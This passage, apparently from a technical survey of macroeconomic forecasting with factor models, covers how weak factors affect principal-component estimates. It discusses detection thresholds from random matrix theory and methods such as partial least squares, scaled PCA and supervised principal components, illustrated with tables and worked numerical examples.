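With T = 200 and every constant set to one, the bound takes the following values.

| Predictors | Averaging term, α = 0.5 | Loading term, α = 0.5 | Sum, α = 0.5 | Sum, α = 0.75 | Sum, α = 1 |
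|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.0100 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.012 | 0.0025 |
| 740 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.008 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |

For a strong factor the sum keeps falling. For α = 0.5 it falls until about N = 740 and then rises, and it is more than twice as large with 10,000 predictors as with 100. The reason is easiest to see if the factor moves about √N of the predictors. Enlarging the panel from 400 to 10,000 then adds 80 predictors that respond to the factor and 9,520 that do not, and the forecaster has to estimate a loading for every added predictor from the same 200 months. For α = 0.75 the minimum is near N = 6,600, and the curve around it is almost flat.

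In general, the sum is smallest when N^(2−α) = αT²/[2(1 − α)], so the N that minimizes it increases with the length of the record. With 400 months instead of 200, the minimum for α = 0.5 is near N = 1,860.

These figures are orders of magnitude from an upper bound, not predictions. The theorem gives the rate at which each term changes with N and T, but not the constant that multiplies it. If the constant on the loading term were 0.1 rather than 1, the minimum for α = 0.5 would move from about 740 predictors to about 3,400. The actual error may also be well below the bound, and may never start to rise as predictors are added. The table does show that the usual argument for a larger panel, that noise averages out, applies to only one of the two terms.

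A good fit to the panel could mislead a forecaster when some factors are weaker. Bai and Ng found that the average squared error of the common components is of order 1/N + 1/T for every α above zero, the same as for strong factors. A weaker factor accounts for a share of the panel's variance that shrinks like N^α/N, and multiplying its average error of N^(−α) by this share gives 1/N. A badly measured factor therefore has little effect on the average fit, since most of the panel hardly depends on it. But if the target depends on it heavily, the full error carries over to the forecast.

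### Single months and unequal strengths

A small average error over all months does not guarantee a small error in the latest month, which the forecast uses. For a single month, Bai and Ng's proof requires α above 1/3. This threshold arises because errors in the factors cause part of the error in each predictor's loading, with a typical size of N^(−(1+α)/2). In the worst case, these loading errors line up with the month's noise in all N predictors. The sum is then of order N × N^(−(1+α)/2), and dividing by N^α gives N^((1−3α)/2), which goes to zero only if α exceeds 1/3. T must also be large relative to N^(3(1−α)/2).

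For a normal approximation, this remainder must be small relative to the ordinary sampling error of N^(−α/2). The ratio of the two is N^((1−2α)/2), which shrinks to zero only if α exceeds 1/2. Three further conditions relate N to T, but if N and T grow in proportion, α above 1/2 is enough to satisfy them all.

Treating estimated factors as known likewise requires a stricter condition, that √T/N^α rather than √T/N goes to zero, again with α above 1/2. In the panel of January 1970, √T/N was 0.07, but √T/N^α would be 0.55 if α were 0.6. A researcher can compute the standard errors without knowing α, because the formulas are the same as for strong factors, but whether the standard errors are reliable depends on α.

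Some authors rule out α below 1/2. Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Can Principal Component Analysis Preserve the Sparsity in Factor Loadings?*, measure strength by the number of non-zero loadings and assume that it grows faster than √N. They cite earlier arguments that only such factors matter for asset pricing and aggregate fluctuations, and that weaker ones cannot be identified without prior restrictions. The difference from Bai and Ng is partly one of aim. Freyaldenhoven (2022), whose work Bai and Ng discuss, needs α above 1/2 because he wants to recover each factor separately, whereas Bai and Ng only need to recover some rotation of the factors. That is also enough for a forecaster who keeps all the factors.

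Factors in one panel will usually differ in strength. Bai and Ng order them from α_1, the strongest, to α_r, the weakest, and find that the average error for the whole set is of order

N^(−α_r) + (N^(1−α_r)/T)²

Only the weakest factor's strength affects how fast the total error falls, because the largest error dominates the sum. With 400 predictors, the averaging term is 0.0025 for a strong factor and 0.05 for one with α = 0.5, so the weaker factor accounts for 95% of the total. Having a strong factor alongside a weaker one does not reduce the error and can even increase it. The average squared error of the loadings contains the term N^(α_1−α_r)/T, which is 1/T when all strengths are equal. With α_1 = 1, α_r = 0.5, 400 predictors and 200 months, this term is 0.1 instead of 0.005.

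Each factor's estimate converges at its own rate, so a strong factor is still estimated well even when the others are weaker. In simulations with three factors of unequal strength, Bai and Ng estimated the first more precisely than the third. A forecaster who uses only the k strongest factors as regressors can treat their estimates as the true factors if the k-th has a strength above 1/2 and √T/N^(α_k) goes to zero. The weakest factor therefore limits the forecast only if the target depends on it, in which case leaving it out avoids the estimation error but loses the signal.

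### Rates for the forecast

Boot and Keijsers carried these results over to the predictable part of the target, γ′f_T, assuming that the forecaster knows the number of factors. Their rates are for the forecast error itself, not its square. For strong factors they recover min(√N, √T). If α is below one and N and T grow in proportion, the error is of order

N^(−α/2) + N^(−(3α−1)/2)

The first part is the square root of the averaging term. The second part goes to zero only if α exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for the factors of a single month. The second part dominates when α is below 1/2, and the two parts are equal when α is 1/2.

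The result is better if the noise in each predictor is independent over time. The error is then of order N^(−α/2) + T^(−1/2), and the threshold of 1/3 disappears. The next table shows, for both rates, the factor by which N and T must each grow to halve the error.

| α | Noise correlated over time | Noise independent over time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 1,024 | 32 |
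| 0.3 | No guarantee | 102 |

Independence over time affects how fast the error falls only when α is below 0.5, where it determines whether more data are of any practical use. Even at α = 0.5, the error falls slowly. A forecaster with 100 predictors and 100 months of data would need 1,600 of each to halve it.

The requirement is stricter when a panel grows mainly by adding predictors. Boot and Keijsers let T grow like N^γ, where the exponent γ (unrelated to the coefficients) lies between 0 and 1. The error then contains a term of order N^(−(3α−3+2γ)/2), and α > 1 − 2γ/3 is sufficient for consistency. With independent noise, the condition is α + γ > 1.

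| T grows like | Noise correlated over time | Noise independent over time |
|---|---|---|
| N^0.9 | α above 0.4 | α above 0.1 |
| N^0.5 | α above 0.67 | α above 0.5 |
| N^0.1 | α above 0.93 | α above 0.9 |

When the number of predictors, N, grows in proportion to the square of the number of months, T, a factor that moves only √N of the predictors is too weak under either assumption. If T hardly grows as N increases, the factor has to be nearly strong.

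If the noise is independent across months and the forecaster estimates the loadings only from months before T, the noise in month T is independent of the errors in the estimated loadings, so the products that make up the loading term can cancel. Noise that persists from month to month makes the two dependent through the months just before T. Boot and Keijsers remark that extracting the components from a panel that includes month T also makes them dependent, and that the results available so far then give only the slower rate. Stock and Watson's procedure includes the latest month. Nobody has shown that this makes their forecasts worse, and the extra months improve the estimates of the loadings.

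Independence over time is a strong assumption for macroeconomic panels. Stock and Watson allowed for serial correlation in the noise because economic series show it. With such correlation, the slower rates apply unless the factors are strong enough for the difference to vanish.

The same conditions on α are sufficient for ridge regression, which keeps every predictor and shrinks the coefficients, although its rate can be slower.

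### From a growing panel to a given one

A single panel does not reveal α, and what matters for today's forecast is the actual sum of squared loadings, S. Putting S in place of N^α in Bai and Ng's bound, with constants of one, gives

1/S + (N/(TS))²

With 100 predictors, 200 months and S = 10, the bound is about 0.10, whether ten predictors have loadings of one or all hundred have squared loadings of 0.1. The exponent matters only for guessing how the bound will change when predictors are added. Suppose the forecaster adds 300 predictors. If they respond to the factor as the first hundred did, S rises to 40 and the bound falls to 0.03. If S rises to 20, the bound falls to 0.06. If none of the new predictors respond, S stays at 10 and the bound rises to 0.14. The forecaster can tell these cases apart in advance only by knowing something about the candidate predictors.

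The theorems also assume that the number of factors stays fixed as the panel grows. Bai concedes that larger datasets may contain more factors. He gives the example of pooling Asian and US stock markets, which raises the number once, to a new fixed level. Each additional factor in the regression adds about σ_ε²/T to the expected squared forecast error, so adding new categories of predictors has a drawback as well as a benefit.

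Simulations show roughly how large a panel must be for the limit theory to be accurate. In 2006 Bai and Ng generated panels with two strong factors and checked how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the predictable part of the target. With 50 predictors, 200 months and independent noise of equal variance, their simplest interval did so 94% of the time. When neighbouring predictors had correlated noise, the share fell to 73%, and an interval designed to allow for such correlation reached only 78%. With 200 predictors, that second interval reached 93%. Intervals for the outcome itself contained it 93% to 96% of the time in all these cases, because the unpredictable shock made up most of their width. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models* reports that intervals built by resampling the data are more accurate than those from the limiting formulas when N is relatively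 small.

In Boot and Keijsers's simulations, with two factors and with N and T between 100 and 500, the forecasts behaved as the theory predicts even in small panels as long as the noise was independent over time. When the noise had an autocorrelation of 0.7, forecasts from principal components became noticeably worse if the factors were weak and the panel small. Boot and Keijsers attribute this to persistent noise, which raises the largest eigenvalue that noise produces, so one of the two leading components may consist of noise while a true factor drops to third place. A forecaster who keeps exactly two components, the correct number of factors, then discards that factor. Choosing the number of components that gave the best forecasts in hindsight removed much of the loss, and for weak factors that number was far larger than two.

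## Theory: when principal components lose the factor

In Boot and Keijsers's simulations, a component made of noise sometimes outranked a true factor. A separate line of theory calculates when this happens. It treats factors of bounded strength, whose sum of squared loadings settles at a fixed number d as the panel grows, and it lets N and T grow together at a fixed ratio c = N/T. Onatski (2007), in *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*, derived the main formulas for normally distributed noise that is independent across predictors and months and has the same variance everywhere. Here the factor and the noise both have variance one. (If the noise variance is σ², d/σ² takes the place of d.)

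### Large eigenvalues from pure noise

A panel of 100 independent series with unit variance has no factor. Its true covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every eigenvalue equals one. The sample covariance matrix differs because two independent series almost never have a sample correlation of exactly zero. With 100 months of data, a chance correlation is typically about 0.1 in size, and 100 series form 4,950 pairs. A weighted sum with weights fixed in advance still has a sample variance close to one, since the chance correlations mostly offset each other. But the first principal component uses the weights that give the largest variance in this particular sample, and with 100 weights to choose, some combination always makes the chance correlations add up.

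In an example from Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* (2006), ten independent series with ten observations each had sample eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07, although the true eigenvalues all equal one.

Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that, as N and T grow, the non-zero eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)², where c = N/T. With a quarter as many series as months, that range is 0.25 to 2.25, and with equal numbers it is 0 to 4. When N exceeds T, at most T eigenvalues can be non-zero, and they must add up to the total variance of the panel, about N. With 400 series and 100 months, they average 4 and range from 1 to 9. With 1,600 series, each no noisier than before, they average 16 and range from 9 to 25.

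### The detection threshold

A factor gives the true covariance matrix one larger eigenvalue, d + 1. Onatski's theorem gives the limit of the corresponding sample eigenvalue as

1 + c + d + c/d  if d > √c

(1 + √c)²  if d ≤ √c

The sum d + c/d is smallest at d = √c, where the first line equals the second. As d falls to √c, the factor's eigenvalue therefore falls to the upper end of the noise range. Below √c, the top eigenvalue does not depend on d.

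Noise also raises the factor's own sample eigenvalue, so the true eigenvalue does not have to exceed the noise range. With N = T, a factor with d = 1.5 has a true eigenvalue of 2.5, well inside the range from 0 to 4, but its sample eigenvalue is about 4.17. *Linear Regression with Common Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) states that a factor appears only if its singular value exceeds the upper edge of the noise, which is right as an order of magnitude but too strict as an exact threshold. The location of the threshold is hard to explain without the algebra, and Johnstone remarked that a good heuristic explanation was still lacking.

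The same threshold governs the estimated factor. Its squared correlation with the true factor converges to

(d² − c) / [d(d + 1)]  if d > √c

and to zero otherwise. Onatski explains the result as a compromise. The first component maximizes total variance, part of which comes from the factor and part from whatever pattern in the noise happens to vary most. That pattern is random, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the pattern has almost no correlation with the factor. Above the threshold the component mixes the two. Below it, the component follows the noise pattern and points in a random direction. The factor has not left the data, but it is spread thinly over a great many components.

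Subtracting the squared correlation from one gives the share of the estimated factor's variance that is error, and this share splits into two parts:

1/(d + 1) + c/[d(d + 1)]

The first part, like the averaging term for weaker factors, would remain even if the forecaster knew every loading. The second part comes from estimating the loadings. With d fixed, adding more predictors and more time periods leaves both parts unchanged, so the estimate is inconsistent.

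Statisticians more often give the formula for the loadings, which has d + c instead of d + 1 in the denominator. When N is larger than T, the loadings are therefore harder to recover than the factor. With d = 4 and c = 4, the squared correlation is 0.60 for the factor and 0.375 for the loadings.

The formulas are asymptotic limits, but they are also reasonably accurate in small panels. Onatski simulated 1,000 panels with twice as many predictors as months. The average correlation was reasonably close to the formula with 40 predictors and 20 months, and very close with 200 predictors and 100 months.

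### Two ways to enlarge the same panel

Suppose a forecaster has 100 predictors and 100 months of data, and the factor's total squared loading, d, is 4, an average of 0.04 per predictor. If the forecaster adds predictors that contain only noise, d stays at 4, but if the new predictors respond to the factor as the first 100 do, d grows in proportion to the number of predictors, N.

| Predictors | Noise range ends at | Factor's eigenvalue, pure noise added | Squared correlation, pure noise added | Factor's eigenvalue, informative predictors added | Squared correlation, informative predictors added |
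|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 9 | 10 | 0.60 | 21.25 | 0.93 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 81.25 | 0.98 |

With 1,600 predictors, √c is 4. In the panel enlarged with noise, d has then only just reached the threshold without exceeding it, and the first component is useless. In the other panel d has risen to 64 and the estimate is nearly perfect. For a target equal to the factor plus a shock of variance one, the mean squared forecast error in the first case goes from 1.25 to 1.40 to 2.00, which is no better than forecasting the average every month. In the second it goes from 1.25 to 1.07 to 1.02. (These figures leave out the small error from estimating the target equation.)

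Added predictors can help even if they are weaker than the old ones. Adding 300 predictors keeps the squared correlation at 0.75 if d rises from 4 to about 5.8, which requires the new predictors to have an average squared loading of 0.006. That corresponds to a correlation with the factor of about 0.08, too small to notice in any one series over 100 months. This low threshold depends on the noise being independent. Onatski points out that the formula gives theoretical support to Boivin and Ng's finding that more data can make the estimates worse, since new predictors always raise c but raise d only if they are informative.

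### Where the threshold comes from

Physicists studied this effect before economists did. In 1996 Reimann and colleagues described a point below which a sample gives no usable information about a hidden direction, an effect called "retarded classification". In statistics, Johnstone proposed the spiked covariance model in 2001. Its covariance matrix has a few large eigenvalues, the spikes, and the rest equal one, so a factor model with independent noise of equal variance is a special case. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché studied complex-valued data with N no larger than T in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). They proved that the top sample eigenvalue separates from the rest only if some true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(N/T). They conjectured the same threshold for real data, and in 2006 Baik and Silverstein, and separately Paul, extended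 the analysis to that case.

Those results concern the size of the eigenvalues. Johnstone and Lu had shown in 2004 that the direction of the leading component also fails to converge to the true one, and Paul calculated the size of the error. Johnstone and Paul later named the effects eigenvalue spreading, eigenvalue bias and eigenvector inconsistency. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes the last as "perhaps least recognized of the three".

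Much of this work treats successive observations as independent, which suits genetics better than economics. Onatski allowed the factors to persist from month to month and to be non-normal. The version he published in 2012 also allows noise correlated across predictors and over time. The estimates are still inconsistent and there is still a threshold, but the threshold depends on the pattern of correlation, and the forecaster generally has to compute it numerically.

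### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Onatski proved that principal components are inconsistent when d stays fixed as the panel grows, and Bai and Ng proved that they are consistent when d grows like N^α, for any α above zero. In the formula above, with c fixed, the share of error goes to zero if d grows without limit, however slowly, and stays positive if d stays bounded. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, accordingly present their consistency proof for α between zero and one as a complement to Onatski's result. Fan, Yan and Zheng (2024), in *When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?*, call the bounded case the "super-weak" factor model.

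A consistent estimate can still be inaccurate in a panel of realistic size. If d = N^0.1 and N = T, the squared correlation is 0.37 with 100 predictors and only 0.60 with 10,000, although the theorem guarantees that it approaches one as the panel grows.

Conversely, a factor that is strong by definition can be undetectable in a given panel. In 1989 Brown simulated stock returns with four factors, calibrated to the New York Stock Exchange, and found that only one was visible in the eigenvalues. Harding later explained why, and Johnstone presents the example with 80 periods and 50 to 200 stocks. Every stock responds to all four factors, so α = 1. But with Johnstone's parameters and 200 stocks, d is only about 1.1 for each of the other three factors, below the threshold of 1.6. Since d grows in proportion to N and the threshold in proportion to √N, these factors would become detectable at about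 400 stocks. Brown's own loadings varied less from stock to stock, and with them detection would take about 100,000 stocks. Onatski's limit is therefore a better guide for a panel of 200 stocks, even though Bai and Ng's assumption is true.

### Judging which limit fits a panel

A forecaster can begin with a scree plot, which shows the sample eigenvalues in descending order. If a few are much larger than the rest, the strong-factor formulas should be accurate. If there is no clear gap, the bounded-strength formulas are safer. Onatski (2014), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Squared Estimation Error in Misspecified Factor Models*, compared the two approximations in simulated panels with three factors. In one panel with 100 predictors, 100 months and four times as much common variance as noise, the first three eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest and both approximations were close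 to the truth. In another, with four times as much noise as common variance, the separation was unclear, and even the best choice of components left a squared error equal to 69% of the variance of the common part. Across his simulations, the strong-factor approximation was slightly better when factors were strong, and the bounded-strength approximation was better by a wider margin when they were weak. A forecaster in doubt therefore loses little by using the bounded-strength formulas.

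In real panels, the eigenvalues often form a continuum with no clear gap. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* describes a 2019 model with "local" factors, each affecting only a subset of the variables, as a way to account for this pattern.

The eigenvalue formula can also be used to estimate d from an observed eigenvalue. Suppose a panel of 400 predictors and 100 months has noise of variance one and a top eigenvalue of 10. The formula gives 5 + d + 4/d = 10, and the solution above the threshold is d = 4. Simply subtracting the noise variance from the eigenvalue would give d = 9, more than twice as large. At d = 4, the squared correlation is 0.60. If the noise is correlated, its eigenvalues have a different range, and this calculation can badly overstate the factor's strength.

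Counting factors also becomes harder. Onatski calls the number above the threshold the "effective" number of factors, and in this setting we can estimate that number from the data but not, in general, the true one. Bai and Ng's widely used 2002 criteria give the right number when factors are strong, but they give zero when d stays bounded.

A detectable factor can also be too weak to improve an estimate of the panel's common component. With independent noise, Onatski's condition for an improvement is d > 1 + c + 3c/d. When N = T, this requires d above 3, although the factor is detectable from d = 1. Including a weak factor does less harm in a forecast regression, because a poorly measured factor receives a smaller coefficient and an unnecessary regressor adds little forecast error. *Fixed-order PCA* (2026) supports the view that extra components are mostly harmless, because they look like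 noise and are nearly perpendicular to the true factors, provided that the true factors' strength grows without limit.

### Using persistence to find weaker factors

The results so far are for ordinary principal components, which ignore the order of the months. Economic factors tend to persist, which gives forecasters another way to distinguish them from noise. *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (Lyu and Yuan, 2026) builds on earlier methods for finding factors from correlations between one month and the next.

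Ordinary principal components start from the products x_t x_t′, summed over months. These contain each month's noise multiplied by itself, which never averages to zero. Lyu and Yuan's simplest alternative multiplies each month's predictors by the previous month's, x_t x_{t−1}′, and adds the transpose. If the noise is uncorrelated over time, the noise products average to zero, even between predictors whose noise is correlated within the month, but a factor with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its contribution.

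Suppose ten predictors in one category have noise with variance one and pairwise correlation 0.6, and a factor with d = 4 moves only predictors outside the category. The category's shared noise has an eigenvalue of 6.4 and the factor has one of 5, so ordinary principal components rank the noise first, however long the record. In the matrix of covariances between neighbouring months, averaged over time, the factor has an eigenvalue of 3.6 and the noise contributes nothing if it is uncorrelated from month to month. But if all the noise has an autocorrelation of 0.7, the category's eigenvalue is 4.5 and the factor's is 4.3, so the noise ranks first again. This happens whenever the noise's autocorrelation exceeds two thirds.

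The general method gives a weight to each lag, including lag zero, which on its own gives ordinary principal components. To choose the weights, Lyu and Yuan hide a random subset of the panel's entries and keep the weights that best predict the hidden entries. They prove that this procedure selects good weights over bad ones in certain comparisons, but not that it finds the best weights available.

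For the version with neighbouring months, they prove that the estimated loadings are consistent up to rotation if the noise is uncorrelated over time, the factors follow a positively autocorrelated process and the forecaster knows the number of factors. The weakest factor's d must also become large relative to both N/T and √(N/T). When N and T grow in proportion, d therefore still has to grow without limit, and Onatski's theorem still applies. d can stay bounded, or even shrink towards zero, only if T grows faster than N. For factors that change smoothly, averaging over B lags relaxes the √(N/T) requirement to √(N/(TB)).

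This helps a forecaster less than the result for the loadings suggests. The error in the factors remains of order 1/√d, because better loadings don't reduce the noise left in a single month's weighted sum. With d = 4 and independent noise, even perfect loadings give a squared correlation of 0.80 between the estimated and true factor.

The simulations show the same pattern. With 100 predictors, 1,000 months and noise that was correlated across predictors but not over time, the method cut the average error in the loadings from 0.323 to 0.244, but it cut the error in the factors only from 0.709 to 0.664. When the noise was also uncorrelated across predictors, the two methods performed almost equally well.

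Lyu and Yuan also tried filling in hidden entries of FRED-MD, a public monthly panel of US macroeconomic and financial series, using 121 series and 777 months. With one factor and a tenth of the entries hidden, the weighted method and ordinary principal components both had a relative error of 0.165. With two factors, the error rose to 0.311 for the weighted method and 0.442 for principal components, but their diagnostic for the number of factors had selected one. They did not convert the series to growth rates for this test, and filling gaps is easier than forecasting, so this is weak evidence about forecasts.

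## Theory: choosing and weighting predictors by their relation to the target

The estimates discussed so far use only the panel, so they are the same for every target. Giovannelli and Proietti, in *On the Selection of Common Factors for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, point out that a diffusion index ranks its components by how much they vary. A factor that drives the target but moves few predictors therefore ranks low. They instead regress the target on all the components and keep the significant ones. This works if one component captures the factor, but no selection of components can recover a factor that noise has spread thinly over many of them. Other methods use the target earlier, when choosing or weighting the predictors.

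### A factor in 20 of 500 predictors

Suppose a panel has N = 500 predictors and T = 100 months, and each predictor has independent noise of variance one. A factor with variance one has a loading of 0.5 on 20 of the predictors and zero on the other 480. The sum of squared loadings, d, is 5, and N/T is also 5. The target equals the previous month's factor, so the only difficulty is measuring the factor. *Prediction When Factors are Weak*, by Giglio, Xiu and Zhang, uses an example of this kind. A forecaster who knew the loadings would have a mean squared forecast error of 1/(d + 1), or 0.17, while forecasting the average every month gives an error of 1.

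The detection threshold is √5, or 2.24, so principal components do find this factor. The squared correlation between the first component and the factor is 0.67. The forecast is also too small when the forecaster estimates the component's weights from past months and applies them to a new one. Because the weights partly fit past noise, the component's variance is about 12 in the months used for estimation but only about 3 in a new month. A regression on the past component produces a coefficient suited to the larger variance, so the forecast is half the right size. Its squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a correctly scaled forecast from the same component.

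Giglio and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a factor moves N₀ of the N predictors and N/(N₀T) approaches a constant δ, the forecast from principal components converges to 1/(1 + δ) times the correct forecast. Here the loadings are below one, so d replaces N₀, and δ = 500/(5 × 100) = 1.

Stock and Watson's procedure avoids the shrinkage in this example because it extracts the component from a panel that includes the latest month. This works only if the noise has the same variance every month and is uncorrelated between months. Otherwise, as Giglio and colleagues show, the estimated factor converges to a mixture of the factor and a pattern in the noise.

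Including the latest month also carries a risk. Suppose there is no factor, N is much larger than T, and the noise is larger in the latest month. The first component is then close to zero in every month except the last, where it is large. A regression on the near-zero values gives an erratic coefficient, which the forecaster multiplies by the large final value. Giglio and colleagues prove that the variance of this forecast grows without limit.

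### Partial least squares and the three-pass regression filter

The most direct way to use the target is to weight each predictor by its covariance with it. Partial least squares does this in four steps:

1. Compute the covariance of each predictor with the target.
2. Use these covariances as weights and add up the weighted predictors. The sum is the first component.
3. Regress the target and every predictor on this component, and keep the residuals.
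4. Repeat with the residuals for as many components as the forecaster wants.

Kelly and Pruitt's three-pass regression filter, published in 2015, reaches a similar result through ordinary regressions. The first pass regresses each predictor on a proxy for the relevant factor, usually the target itself, over all months. For each month, the second pass regresses the predictors' values on their first-pass slopes, and the slope from this regression is the month's factor estimate. The third pass regresses the target on these estimates. With standardized predictors and the target as the proxy, the filter gives the same forecast as partial least squares with one component. Kelly and Pruitt proved that the forecast approaches the best one the factors allow if the relevant factors are strong. The filter needs only as many proxies as there are relevant factors, whereas principal component analysis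 must also estimate any irrelevant factors that account for more of the panel's variance.

When a factor is faint, the many small weights on irrelevant predictors bias the forecast. In the example, the 20 relevant predictors have covariances of about 0.5 with the target. The other 480 have true covariances of zero, but in 100 months their sample covariances are typically about 0.1 in size. The squared weights then add up to about 5 for the relevant predictors and another 5 for the irrelevant ones, so about half the squared weight in partial least squares comes from chance, even though the method uses the target. Giglio and colleagues prove that the partial least squares forecast converges to the correct forecast multiplied by 1/(1 + δ), the same bias as for principal components.

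Partial least squares also overfits more easily than principal components. If the panel contains no factor and N and T are of similar size, the principal components forecast converges to zero, the correct value, but the one-component partial least squares forecast does not.

### Removing predictors before extracting factors

Bai and Ng proposed "targeted predictors" in 2008. Under their hard thresholding rule, the forecaster tests separately whether each predictor helps predict the target, drops those with a t-statistic below some cutoff and extracts principal components from the rest. Soft thresholding instead puts all the predictors in one penalized regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, and keeps the predictors with non-zero coefficients. Because the regression considers the predictors jointly, it can drop a series that adds little to similar ones already included. Bai and Ng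 justified the method on practical grounds and did not prove a theorem about the forecast.

In the example, each relevant predictor has a correlation of 0.45 with the target, which is more than four standard errors from zero. A cutoff of 1.96 therefore keeps nearly all 20. It also keeps about 24 of the 480 irrelevant ones, since 5% of them pass by chance. The panel shrinks from 500 predictors to about 44, and d is still close to 5.

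A fixed 5% error rate becomes a problem as the panel grows. With 48,000 irrelevant predictors instead of 480, about 2,400 would pass, and the 20 relevant ones would make up less than 1% of the selected panel, compared with 4% of the original 500. Chao and Swanson (2022), in *Selecting the Relevant Variables for Factor Estimation in a Factor-Augmented VAR Model*, design a test that avoids this problem. Their model is a vector autoregression, in which several observed series and the unobserved factors all depend on one another's past values. A predictor is relevant if at least one of its loadings is non-zero. They prove that the probabilities of keeping any irrelevant predictor and of dropping a relevant one both go to zero as the data grow.

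The proof relies on a self-normalized statistic, which divides a sum by a measure of spread computed from the same terms. An extreme month raises both the numerator and the denominator, so it can't by itself push an irrelevant predictor past the cutoff. Ordinary correlation screens usually require extreme values to be exponentially rare, a condition that financial data often violate. Chao and Swanson require only that a limited number of moments exist.

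They also show how principal components can fail without screening. If N₁ predictors are relevant, the method requires N/(TN₁) to go to zero, which is Bai and Ng's condition for weaker factors in different notation. In a one-factor example that severely violates this condition, the estimated factor converges to zero whatever its true value, so regressing the target on it cannot recover the signal.

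### Scaling instead of removing

A cutoff treats a predictor just above it very differently from one just below. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Scaled PCA*, keep every predictor but change its variance. They regress the target on each standardized predictor separately, multiply the predictor by its slope and extract principal components from the rescaled panel. Principal components favour series with large variances, which in the rescaled panel are the series that predict the target well.

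In the example, all the predictors had equal variance before rescaling. The relevant predictors have slopes of about 0.45 and the others have slopes of about 0.1 in absolute value, so after rescaling the variance of a relevant series is typically about twenty times that of an irrelevant one.

Scaling reduces the noise from irrelevant predictors but does not eliminate it. An irrelevant predictor's slope is of order 1/√T, so its variance in the rescaled panel is of order 1/T, and enough of these predictors can still outweigh the factor. Hounyo and Li prove that the forecast is again scaled down by a factor of 1/(1 + δ), but δ is now the limit of N/(N₀T²). The bias therefore matters only once the number of predictors is comparable to N₀T², rather than N₀T.

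In *Supervised Dynamic PCA*, Gao and Tsay (2023) generalize the scaling step by regressing the target on each predictor and several of its past values, then replacing the predictor with the fitted value. An indicator that leads the target by four months can then contribute at the right lag. The method of Huang and colleagues is the special case without past values. Because the slopes depend on the target and the horizon, forecasts for next month and next year can use different factors.

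### Supervised principal components

Bair and Tibshirani introduced supervised principal components in 2004 to predict the survival of cancer patients from the activity of thousands of genes. Their version screens the predictors once and extracts all the components from those that pass. Giglio and colleagues turned this into an iteration that finds one factor at a time:

1. Compute the correlation of each predictor with the target, and select a fixed number of predictors with the largest correlations in absolute value. In their notation this number is qN, where q is a fraction of the panel.
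2. Extract the first principal component of the selected predictors. This is the first estimated factor.
3. Regress the target and all N predictors on this factor, including the predictors that were not selected, and replace each series by its residuals.
4. Go back to the first step with the residuals. Stop when the qN-th largest covariance with the target's residual is below a threshold c, or after a chosen number of factors.
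5. Apply the estimated weights to the latest month's predictors, multiply each factor by its estimated coefficient and add up.

Giglio, Xiu and Zhang (2025), in *Test Assets and Weak Factors*, use the same iteration to choose assets for estimating risk premia.

If the forecaster selects 20 predictors in the example, about 19 are relevant and one is included by chance. The first component of these 20 is nearly as good as one based on known loadings. The table gives approximate large-panel calculations for the single-component methods, all with weights estimated from past months.

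| Method | Squared correlation with the factor | Mean squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components of all 500 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Partial least squares | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Scaled principal components | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Targeted predictors, cutoff 1.96 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Supervised principal components, best 20 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Known loadings | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain comes from not fitting the noise in 480 irrelevant predictors. The three methods that remove or shrink these predictors perform similarly, and a different cutoff could change their ranking.

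### Why one screening is not enough

With a single factor, one round of selection is sufficient. Giglio and colleagues give two examples in which it fails with two.

In the first case, a strong factor moves every predictor, a faint one moves only a few, and the target depends on both. Suppose the target in the 500-predictor panel is the sum of the faint factor and a strong factor on which all 500 predictors load by varying amounts. Almost every predictor is then correlated with the target through the strong factor, so a screen removes few of them. Extracting two components from the remaining predictors recovers the strong factor easily, but the faint one is again hidden among nearly 500 series. The iteration first estimates the strong factor and subtracts it from the target and every predictor. What remains of the target is the faint factor, which only the 20 relevant predictors share, so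 the second screen can find them.

In the second example, both factors are strong and the screen removes too much. The target is f₁, half of the predictors measure f₁ + f₂, and the other half measure f₂ alone. The two factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The predictors that measure f₂ alone are uncorrelated with the target, so a single screen discards them. The remaining predictors measure only f₁ + f₂, whose squared correlation with the target is 0.5 however many predictors there are.

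The iteration fixes this because it also computes residuals for the discarded predictors. Regressing the target on f₁ + f₂ leaves (f₁ − f₂)/2, and regressing f₂ on the same sum leaves (f₂ − f₁)/2. Apart from noise, the discarded predictors' residuals are therefore perfectly negatively correlated with the target's residual. The next round selects these predictors and recovers f₁ − f₂, and the two estimated factors together determine f₁. A predictor uncorrelated with the target can thus be essential, because it measures what the forecaster needs to subtract from the other predictors.

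### The subset assumption

Giglio and colleagues assume that every factor is strong within some subset of N₀ predictors, but not necessarily in the whole panel. Specifically, the smallest eigenvalue of Λ₀′Λ₀, where Λ₀ contains the subset's loadings, must be at least κN₀ for some fixed κ > 0. N₀ must grow without limit, but N₀/N may go to zero quickly. The forecaster doesn't need to know which predictors belong to the subset, and there can be many such subsets.

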